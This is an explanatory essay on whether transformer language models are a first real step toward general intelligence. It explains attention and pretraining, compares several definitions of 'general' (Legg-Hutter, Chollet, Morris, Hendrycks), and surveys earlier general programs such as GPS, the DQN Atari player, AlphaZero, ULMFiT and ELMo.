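# Are transformers the first real step toward general intelligence, or more progress in narrow AI?

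## The claim and the systems it is about

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It could only play chess, and its engineers would have had to write a different program to translate a letter. A present-day language model is a program that predicts text. It can translate letters, summarise reports and write computer code, all with the same set of stored numbers. Nearly every prominent language model since 2018 has used a design called the transformer.

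Some researchers see this versatility as the first real step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Others see it as more progress in narrow AI. In their view, the models are text predictors so good, and trained on so much text, that this one skill is useful for many tasks. The two camps often agree about what the models can do but disagree about what kind of system is producing the results, so it helps to know how the models work.

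### Neural networks, parameters and training

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Text, an image or a sound goes in as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies those numbers by stored numbers called parameters, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The next layer does the same to the new list, using its own parameters. A small network has thousands of parameters, while GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion.

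A network's parameters start out random, so its first outputs are nonsense. Training then repeats one cycle a very large number of times. The network processes an example, and the training program measures how far the output is from the right answer. For each parameter, the program calculates whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error, then adjusts it slightly in that direction. Engineers choose the design, the data and the measure of error, but they don't set the parameters by hand. The resulting skill is spread across the parameters, where nobody can simply look it up, so people can argue in good faith about what a network has learned in a way they could not about Deep Blue.

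### Attention, worked through on one sentence

The meaning of a word depends on other words, some of them far away in the text. Until 2017, the leading translation programs mostly handled this with recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. Many also used attention, which lets the program draw directly on particular words of the source sentence while producing the translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by a team working mainly at Google, proposed keeping attention and dropping recurrence, and named the resulting design the transformer.

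Suppose a model processing the sentence "The dog ate because it was hungry" has reached "it". The network represents each word as a list of numbers, from which it calculates three more lists. The survey *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) uses the standard terms query, key and value for these. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what kind of information the position can provide, and the value is the information itself.

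To update "it", the network compares the query of "it" with the key of every word so far. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives one score per word. It then divides each score by a fixed number to keep the scores in a manageable range. In an invented example, the resulting scores are 0 for "The", 3 for "dog", 1 for "ate", 0 for "because" and 1 for "it". The network turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. "Dog" gets a weight of about 0.73, "ate" and "it" get about 0.10 each, and "The" and "because" get about 0.04 each. The network then multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds up the results. The new representation of "it" therefore consists largely of information from "dog", which makes "hungry" a more likely continuation than "broken".

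In the usual notation, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the step that turns scores into weights. A transformer runs several of these operations side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values, so that one can track what a pronoun refers to while another tracks, say, the tense of the verb. It then stacks many such layers, with ordinary network layers in between. No engineer writes in a rule that pronouns point to nouns. The parameters that produce the queries and keys come out of training like all the others.

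A transformer can process every position of a training text at once, because the calculation for one word does not have to wait for the word before it. This suits the chips used for training. According to the abstract of the 2017 paper, the English-to-French model trained in 3.5 days on eight graphics processors, a small fraction of the computation used for the best earlier models, and set a new record for a single model on a standard translation test. The team also trained a separate model to divide English sentences into their grammatical phrases, and it did well. The 2017 design was general in that it could be used for several tasks, but each trained model still did only one.

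### From predicting text to doing tasks

The choice of training task changed this. A language model learns to predict the next token in a text (a token may be a word or a piece of one). Given "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training penalises it more the less probability it gave to the token that came next. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a 50% chance and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

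Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a very large and mixed body of text. Web pages in that text contain questions followed by answers, French phrases followed by their English equivalents, and long articles followed by short summaries. A model that predicts such pages well has to do some question answering, translating and summarising. The blog post *GPT-2* (2019) quotes OpenAI's announcement of the model, which explained that, because the data is varied, the simple goal of predicting words already contains demonstrations of many tasks.

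Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as legal documents or customer questions with good replies, and it changes the model's parameters. A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. It leaves the parameters unchanged and affects the output only while it remains in the input. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, Alexander (2019) showed an essay that GPT-2 had produced on the causes of the American Civil War. One reader pointed out that the prompt had begun with "For today's homework assignment", and that the model had accordingly produced something like a school essay.

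Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores, whereas pretraining trains it to imitate text. The model produces an answer, a person or a program rates it, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers first used this on a large scale to turn raw text predictors into helpful assistants. More recently they have used it on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, to produce reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps are usually readable text, but Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) describes reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a technique called "recurrent depth" to do part of this work in internal calculations that cannot be read. If the reports are right, at least one leading model differs somewhat from the 2017 transformer design, though companies now publish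 so little about how they build their models that outsiders mostly cannot tell by how much.

### The systems, from 2018 to the end of 2026

OpenAI combined the transformer with pretraining in June 2018, in a model now known as GPT-1 (GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer"). Google followed in October with *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a pretrained transformer that uses the words on both sides of a position, whereas the GPT models use only the words before it. Fine-tuned with one extra output layer per task, BERT set new records on eleven language tasks, including question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. This was a large change in practice because researchers were used to designing a separate network for each problem, but each task still needed its own fine-tuned version of BERT.

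OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It was a larger version of GPT-1, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the training data, about eight million web pages. OpenAI tested it without fine-tuning and reported that it had begun to learn to answer questions, summarise and translate from raw text alone, though the company described its scores as far from the best.

By the end of 2026 the strongest models carry out long assignments on their own. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon a day later and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work for days on loosely defined engineering problems, delegate parts of the work to more than a thousand subordinate agents, design hardware components and formalise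 mathematical proofs. OpenAI says its new model writes cleaner code than before and produces slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of a given field, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports. These descriptions, and most of the scores published with them, come from the companies selling the models. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on part of a test of operating a computer and 64.9% on a set of simulated robot tasks, where the previous version scored 27.6%. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, it scores 41.3%, up from 17.9% for the previous version, but still falls short on more than half of the projects.

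### The claim as Scott Alexander made it

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, made the best-known early version of the claim within days of GPT-2's announcement. In the post on hobbits and the Civil War, he had already argued that the brain is a prediction machine, which constantly guesses what its senses will deliver next and builds a model of the world in the course of guessing well. For example, having the concept of a bird helps someone predict a chirping noise. GPT-2 predicts text, and on Alexander's account it too forms a rough model of what the text is about. Given an opening line about Legolas and Gimli attacking some orcs, it produced a story that included Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, though the prompt mentioned none of them, and in which the good side won. The story was also inconsistent about who was present and how many Rings there were. Alexander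 compared the result to a dream, and acknowledged that it would be an exaggeration to say the brain only predicts.

The essay "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence" followed a day later. It opens with a letter from a machine learning researcher who calls GPT-2 a brute-force pattern matcher that blends up the internet and serves the slurry. Alexander accepts the description but says it fits people too. He asks the reader to picture a series of plagiarists. A careless one copies a sentence word for word, a more careful one swaps some of the words, a third restructures the sentence, and the most careful keeps only the idea and puts it in his own words, which nobody calls plagiarism. Alexander concludes that GPT-2 and human writers differ in how finely they blend their material.

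His second argument is about what he calls faculties. GPT-2 could count from one to five, match a phrase to its acronym and write verse of a sort, though it had been trained only to predict words. If small faculties can arise this way, he argued, larger ones such as sustained reasoning may arise in models that predict words better.

He took this to its extreme with a thought experiment about P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. He imagined a text predictor with nearly unlimited data and computing power, trained on text that includes a great many proofs. The simplest way for it to predict the next line of any proof would be to have something with the structure of mathematics in its parameters. The system would then "predict" a proof of the conjecture when prompted with it.

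The thought experiment shows that predicting some texts perfectly would take real mathematical ability, so saying "it only predicts text" doesn't settle what a system can do. It shows much less about any system that someone could build. The argument depends mostly on the words "nearly unlimited", and a predictor with limited data may manage for a long time with shallower regularities, such as which phrases tend to follow which in published proofs. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models go beyond these. Alexander was fairly modest in his claims about the machine, and said he was mainly "trying to play down humans".

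The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued the opposing view in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, saying that predicting words fluently is different from understanding what they are about. If so, more data and bigger networks will keep improving the models' prose without bringing general intelligence much closer.

The claim has since become stronger. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September 2026 that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra meets the definition. Alexander had claimed only a step toward general intelligence. That weaker claim is more useful to examine because it could be true even if Brockman is wrong.

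### Four premises

To say that transformers are the first real step toward general intelligence is to assert four things at once.

1. Earlier systems were narrow. Radford and colleagues (2019), who built GPT-2, described the machine learning systems of their day as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". The word "first" in the claim depends on this, and one clear case of an earlier general program would be enough to put it in doubt.

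2. Transformer models are general in a new way. The list of things they do is very long, and hardly anyone disputes it. What is in dispute is whether the length of the list reflects an ability to take on unfamiliar tasks, or a very large stock of familiar ones absorbed from a very large body of text.

3. The transformer made the difference. The design, the habit of pretraining on everything available and a steep increase in computing power all arrived within a few years of one another. GPT-2 improved on GPT-1 mainly by being bigger, which already hints that the credit may have to be shared. There is also an older expectation on the other side. The author of the blog post that quoted OpenAI's announcement thought that AI would come to resemble the brain, with a different network layout for each kind of work, and so did not expect one design to serve for everything.

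4. This kind of generality leads toward AGI. Alexander's arguments are aimed here. So is the warning of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus against what he called the first-step fallacy, the habit of taking an early success as proof that one is on the way to a distant goal.

The premises can fail separately, with different results. If another design would have done as well as the transformer with the same data and computing power, there was still a step, but people named it after the wrong ingredient. If some program of the 1990s or 2000s turns out to have been general in the relevant sense, transformers are still a real step, but not the first. If the generality of language models does not lead to further progress toward general intelligence, the claim is false, however many tasks the models do and however much money they earn. Three of the four premises also contain the word "general" or its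 opposite, which the people in this argument do not all use in the same sense.

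## What "general" and "narrow" mean

People who argue about AI use the word "general" for three different things. *Breadth* is the number and variety of tasks a system can do. A Swiss Army knife, for example, does many jobs. *Transfer* is using what was learned on one task to help with another, as when someone who speaks Spanish learns Italian faster than someone who speaks only Finnish. *Skill acquisition* is the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks from little experience, as when a new shop assistant can work the till after watching a colleague do it twice.

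The meaning of "narrow" depends on the meaning of "general". A system may be narrow because it does few tasks, because training on one task doesn't help it with others, or because each new task takes new programming or an enormous amount of practice. Deep Blue was narrow in all three senses, so nobody had to specify which they meant. The distinction matters a great deal for language models, because they do a very large number of tasks after a very large amount of training.

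### Breadth across every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defined intelligence in terms of breadth. They condensed many earlier definitions into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed it mathematically.

In their setting, an agent acts in an environment. At each step it receives an observation and a numerical reward, and chooses an action. In chess, for example, the observation is the board, the action is a move, and the reward comes with a win. The agent does not know at the start which environment it is in and has to work this out from what happens. Its universal intelligence is

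Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score;
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment;
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it;
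- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the sum.

Each additional bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they want to reward the use of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but nobody would think that the intelligent answer.

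Deep Blue plays chess superbly but gets a very low score. Chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever worked best. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it improves at least a little in almost every environment. A version that remembers its last two steps scores higher still, because it can also discover patterns such as "alternate between up and down".

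Nobody can compute the score exactly, because finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes the environment. Trying all the shorter programs does not work, since some run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore tried to build a practical test that approximates the definition. The score also depends on the choice of programming language, because an environment with a short description in one language may need a longer one in another, and this can change how two agents compare. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

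Translating a letter or fixing a computer program takes place in a complicated world that would need a long description, so the formula gives such tasks very little weight. A language model could do most office work and barely raise its score. The agent also starts afresh in each environment, so the score doesn't measure whether it can carry lessons from one to the next.

### Breadth measured against people

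More recent definitions replace the space of all environments with the tasks that people do. Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper with Shane Legg among its authors, proposed a grid with performance on one side and generality on the other. Lead author Meredith Ringel Morris gives the levels of performance in her own summary, Morris (2024), in *Levels of AGI*:

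| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The grid has only two values for generality, narrow and general. In ESSEC Metalab's copy, a narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills.

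Morris places the language models of the time at "Emerging AGI", the lowest level of general AI, although they reached Competent or even Expert level at some narrow tasks. "Emerging AGI" describes a system with wide range and roughly the ability of an unskilled person, but the label is easy to misread because it contains "AGI". The framework listed no system at Competent AGI or above. Anyone who accepts the framework therefore accepts that language models are general in breadth, whatever they think of the models' ability.

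Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five grades of generality instead of just "general" and "narrow". Only a system that can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks reaches the top grade. A chatbot can then be rated more general than a chess program and less general than a person, which matches what most people in the debate already believe.

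The grid also needs tests that cover human abilities properly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It bases its tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into groups. Psychologists arrived at the groups by giving people many different tests and finding which ones the same people tend to do well on. The paper scores two OpenAI models on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

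| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving what is known | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
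| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total but still scored zero for storing new information. This part tests everyday tasks, such as recalling the name of someone the user introduced the day before, or summarising the ending of a novel draft the user shared then. Anything the model learns in one conversation is lost before the next unless an outside system saves it and puts it back in the input. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, and the totals are best read as an illustration of the method.

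Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that can't retain anything new could lose only 10 points, and he doubts that such a system deserves to be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses the same problem by replacing the ordinary average with a geometric mean. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, whereas a geometric mean multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so a single zero makes the result zero. On the four parts of working memory, GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 out of 100. The ordinary average is 43.8, while the geometric mean is 1.9, with a small adjustment to keep the zero from making the whole result zero.

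Neither way of averaging is obviously right. A person who loses the ability to form new memories can still hold a conversation and do mental arithmetic, and few people would give her an intelligence score of 1.9. But she would find it very hard to learn a new job. How much the zero matters depends on whether "general" refers to what a system can do now or what it could learn to do.

### Learning, and how much it costs

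François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought it was a mistake to measure what a system can do now. He points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can give a system almost any level of skill, either by writing the knowledge in by hand or by supplying so much training data that the system has seen something close to every situation it will meet. The resulting skill is real, but it may reflect the developers' intelligence or the amount of data more than any ability of the system to learn.

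Chollet uses chess as an example. No one is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. People are therefore right to treat skill at chess as a sign of intelligence in other people. The inference fails for a program that engineers built to play chess. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range of problems.

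He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it had. His full formula averages over tasks and over possible courses of training. Stripped of those, it has roughly this shape:

intelligence ≈ (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs know only the rules of a card game. The first plays well after ten games, and the second needs ten million to play equally well. The first is far more intelligent by this measure. A third program plays best because an engineer has typed in the winning strategy, but it gets almost no credit. The measure includes a difficulty term because some tasks hardly require generalising. For example, a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation never meets a situation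 its designer had not provided for.

Chollet also sorts systems by how widely they generalise, which comes closest to a definition of transfer. He defines generalisation as "the ability to handle situations (or tasks) that differ from previously encountered situations". A program that can tell cats from dogs in new photographs generalises locally. A robot that can make coffee in any stranger's kitchen generalises broadly, because nobody can list in advance all the ways kitchens differ. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones, and in 2019 Chollet saw it only in humans and possibly some other animals. A test can show these abilities only if its tasks are new to the developers as well as to the machine. Otherwise the developers may have prepared the machine for the tasks, knowingly or not, and adding more tasks does not fix that.

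To test for transfer in the stricter sense, researchers train one copy of a system on task A and then on task B, train another copy on B alone, and see whether the first copy learns B faster or ends up better at it. None of the four definitions includes this comparison directly. A system that does both A and B well might have learned them together or separately, and its scores on the two tasks look the same either way.

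Chollet's definition suits critics of language models, since pretraining on a large part of the internet makes the denominator enormous. But experience is hard to count, because a thirty-year-old who learns a card game in ten rounds also draws on thirty years of life and on abilities that evolved long before she was born. Chollet therefore proposes tests that rely only on knowledge close to what humans are born with, so that people and machines start from a similar place. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence consists only of that. There is also a practical reason not to use efficiency alone. A hospital that needs a letter translated from Tamil tonight needs a translator who knows the language, however much reading it took to learn it.

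### Five systems under four definitions

The differences are easier to see when each definition is applied to the same systems. Nobody has run all of these tests, so most of the entries below are inferences from the wording of each definition. AlphaZero is the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

| System | Legg and Hutter | Chollet | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
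|---|---|---|---|---|
| A table of ten million stored answers | Very low | None, as it learns nothing | Narrow | Good on general knowledge, little else |
| A thousand narrow programs behind one menu | Very low, like Deep Blue | Close to none, as the programmers did the learning | Narrow, possibly at a high level | Possibly high, with a program for each ability |
| AlphaZero | Very low once trained for one game, higher for the learning method | Some, but after millions of practice games | Narrow, Superhuman | About 0% |
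| GPT-2 | Unknown, probably low | Low, given eight million web pages of training | Wide range, mostly below Emerging | Below GPT-4's 27% |
| A well-educated adult | Unknown | High, over the tasks people face | General | About 100%, by definition |

Hendrycks and colleagues and Chollet disagree most about the thousand programs. If the programs were chosen to match the ten abilities, the bundle could score many points on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure and almost none on Chollet's. Hendrycks and colleagues try to prevent this by describing kinds of task instead of publishing a fixed set of questions, so that examiners can always write new ones. Chollet would not find that sufficient, and a 1960s program called ANALOGY shows why. It solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, using a method that its author, Thomas Evans, had worked out and written into it, so new puzzles of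 the same kind would not have revealed that the method was his.

The stored answers raise a similar problem for Legg and Hutter. A table of ten million answers would score very low on their measure, but a table that listed a good action for every possible history of observations and rewards would score exactly as high as the learner whose behaviour it copied, because the formula depends only on what an agent does and not on how it works inside. No such table would fit in the universe. Morris and colleagues also chose to judge capabilities rather than processes, whereas Chollet would give the table no credit. This disagreement is close to the centre of the argument about language models. Critics suspect that the models are partly a compressed version of such a table, and defenders reply that compressing it well enough amounts to understanding.

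GPT-2 ranks above AlphaZero on breadth but below it on performance. AlphaZero plays its games better than any human but can do nothing else, while GPT-2 does dozens of things badly. GPT-2 also does not fit properly into the grid of Morris and colleagues, because it has the range of a general system but is less competent than an unskilled person at most of what it attempts.

Most adults have never learned Tamil, bookkeeping or organic chemistry, so in most fields an individual falls well short of the skilled adults who set the standard for the Competent level. She still seems more general than a chatbot that does all three passably, mainly because she could learn any of them. Morris and colleagues account for this by including learning new skills among the tasks of a general system. Hendrycks and colleagues give it less weight. Out of 100 points, they assign ten to storing new information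 and one to adaptation, which they test by having the model infer an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 scored zero on both.

### Whether people are general at all

All of this assumes that a person is a good example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disagrees. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he dismissed the concept on a podcast in late 2025. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records an earlier talk in Paris where he made the point more politely, explaining that his group at Meta preferred the name "Advanced Machine Intelligence" because human intelligence is quite specialised.

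*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues at length that human intelligence is not general. Evolution equipped people to survive in the physical world. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy because it mattered to our ancestors, but it is very hard for a computer. Computers mastered chess decades ago, though it feels hard to people. The paper uses Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, as an example. He is extraordinary compared with other people, but he is weaker than a program that an ordinary computer can run, and no amount of training would close the gap. On this view, people call themselves general because they judge generality by the tasks they can do, and they mostly don't notice their failures at other tasks.

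Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any calculation if it has enough time and memory. He said that both brains and large AI models could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that creatures evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

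Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people don't have unlimited time and memory. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, real brains can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats the others on average if every possible problem is weighted equally.

The theorem is weaker support than it looks, because people don't encounter every possible problem equally often. Legg and Hutter's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues reject as unattainable, gives more weight to simple environments. The point about limited resources is harder to answer. Hassabis's argument also falls short, because an ordinary desktop computer is close to a Turing machine in the same sense, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. His remark about inventing chess is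 more persuasive, because it concerns what people have learned to do within their limits, far outside anything evolution prepared them for.

Most of the dispute goes away if "general" is relative to a range of tasks. Chollet already uses the word this way, taking human tasks as his range and acknowledging that the result is "general" only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but people use words this way all the time without being misled. A general store, for example, sells many kinds of goods but not every kind.

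Which side someone takes in the argument over the word is also a poor guide to how they rate present systems. Hassabis defends general intelligence as a goal, yet at Davos in January 2026 he described current systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the term, but the goal they propose instead, a system that learns new tasks quickly, is very close to Chollet's idea. Ratings also depend on which sense of "general" is used. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* that he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier, but that they still lack the ability to learn from experience. His first point is about breadth, and his second is about skill acquisition.

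### What a first real step would have to show

Judged by breadth, a first real step would be a single trained system that does many different kinds of task at a useful level, when no earlier system did. The tasks should include some that its developers had not planned for. Without that condition, a thousand separate programs behind a menu would qualify, and so would the same menu with more programs added.

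If generality instead means transfer, then however many abilities a system had, training on some tasks would have to make it measurably better at others than a similar system without that training. The benefit would also have to extend further than it did in earlier machines.

For skill acquisition, the system would have to learn tasks unlike those in its training from a small number of examples, and more efficiently than its predecessors. This is the hardest of the three to establish for a language model, because researchers need to know what was in the training data before they can call a task unfamiliar, and the companies that build the strongest models mostly do not publish it. A system that can learn a task but loses it when the conversation ends would only partly meet the requirement, since people are expected to retain the skills they learn.

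## General programs before 2018, and what GPT-2 and GPT-3 added

Whether transformers were the *first* real step toward general intelligence depends on what came before them. Researchers have been trying to write general programs since the 1950s, and some of those programs were general in a reasonable sense of the word.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. According to O'Reilly's *GPS*, a textbook chapter on the program, they envisioned a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description. Simon said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and create".

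GPS worked by reducing the differences between the current state and a goal state. It needed a starting state, a goal state, a set of operators (moves that turn one state into another) and a procedure for finding the differences between two states. It also needed, as UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* explains, a table of which operators might reduce which differences. GPS picked a difference, looked up an operator for it, applied the operator and compared the new state with the goal. If the operator didn't fit the current state, GPS first tried to reach a state where it did.

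Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, uses a small logic problem as an example: turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". One solution takes three moves. R is on the wrong side, so the first move swaps the two halves around the "and". That leaves "if not P then Q" where the goal has "Q or P". The letters are in the wrong order, so the second move rewrites the phrase as the equivalent "if not Q then P". The only remaining difference is between "if" and "or", so the third move turns "if not Q then P" into "Q or P".

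Nothing in this procedure is specific to logic, so Newell gave the program a general core. It took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and handled only abstract objects, operators and differences. A programmer had to write a separate "task environment" containing everything specific to one kind of problem. The 1963 version had two complete task environments, one for symbolic logic, which took 2,100 words, and one for a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, which took 900. The guide has headings for nearly twenty lists and routines that a new task environment might need, including the operators, the table that connects them with differences, and the order in which to tackle the differences.

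Anyone who can fill in that table has already solved much of the hard part of the problem. This was the weak point in the phrase "given a suitable description". *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) took up the question of how to write problems down for such a program, which became a research subject in itself. By 1969 Ernst and Newell had GPS working on eleven kinds of problem, each of which they had described for it. Solving logic problems did not make it better at river-crossing puzzles. The method was general, but the competence came from the programmers, and Chollet would give them most of the credit. Newell was more careful than Simon on this point, and wrote that the program's name expressed both an aspiration to handle a wide range of tasks and the fact that much of the program did not depend on the task.

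### One learning method, many games

DeepMind's Atari player, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, replaced the programmer's table with learning. The program received the screen image and the score. A neural network estimated how many points would eventually follow each possible joystick action, and training corrected these estimates as the program played. The team used the same network design and training settings for 49 games. The program reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them. It scored many times higher than the tester at Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. It scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to get past several dangers before earning any points.

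DeepMind's general method therefore needed no extra programming for a new game, which was a large advance on GPS. But it trained a separate network for each of the 49 games, starting from random parameters each time, so each game took about 38 days' worth of playing time. The resulting networks were narrow. The one that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong, which also involves hitting a ball with a bat.

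AlphaZero, which DeepMind first described in 2017, has the same structure. Given the rules, the chess version played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. DeepMind used the same method for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each. MuZero, published in late 2019, did not need to be given the rules, because it learned to predict the consequences of its own moves. It played 57 Atari games as well as the three board games, again with a separate network for each. Although MuZero came out some months after GPT-2, it took this line of work furthest.

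Someone could reasonably call the learning method behind AlphaZero, rather than the players it produced, the first step toward general intelligence. But the method depends on conditions that games meet and most work does not. A game has a score, and a computer can easily play it millions of times. No program can practise negotiating a lease 44 million times and find out after each attempt how well it did. DeepMind later trained a single network, Gato (2022), to do hundreds of tasks, including playing Atari games and moving a robot arm, but Gato was a transformer.

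### Pretraining before the GPT models

Two systems from early 2018 are stronger rivals, because they got their generality from text, as the GPT models do. Both used recurrent networks.

Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published ULMFiT in January 2018, five months before GPT-1. They trained a network to predict the next word in about 28,000 Wikipedia articles, and then in text similar to that used in the task, such as film reviews. Finally, they used labelled examples to teach it to sort that text into categories. ULMFiT beat the best earlier systems on six text-sorting tasks. In one comparison, a pretrained network with 100 labelled examples did as well as one trained from scratch on up to 100 times as many. This result comes close to the strict test for transfer.

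ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, followed in February. It was a pair of recurrent networks, one reading forwards and the other backwards. Other researchers could feed its internal representations of each word into their own programs. A program for answering questions, for example, would receive a representation of "bank" that already reflected whether the sentence was about money or rivers. Adding ELMo improved the best results on six language tasks.

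If the important step was learning from general text and applying that learning to particular tasks, researchers took it without transformers. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le had already pretrained recurrent networks on text in 2015. How much credit the transformer deserves is a separate question, which depends partly on whether a design like ELMo's could have kept improving with size. No single system trained with ULMFiT or ELMo could handle a broad range of tasks. Each task still needed its own labelled examples and its own final version of the network, and with ELMo researchers also had to design most of that network themselves.

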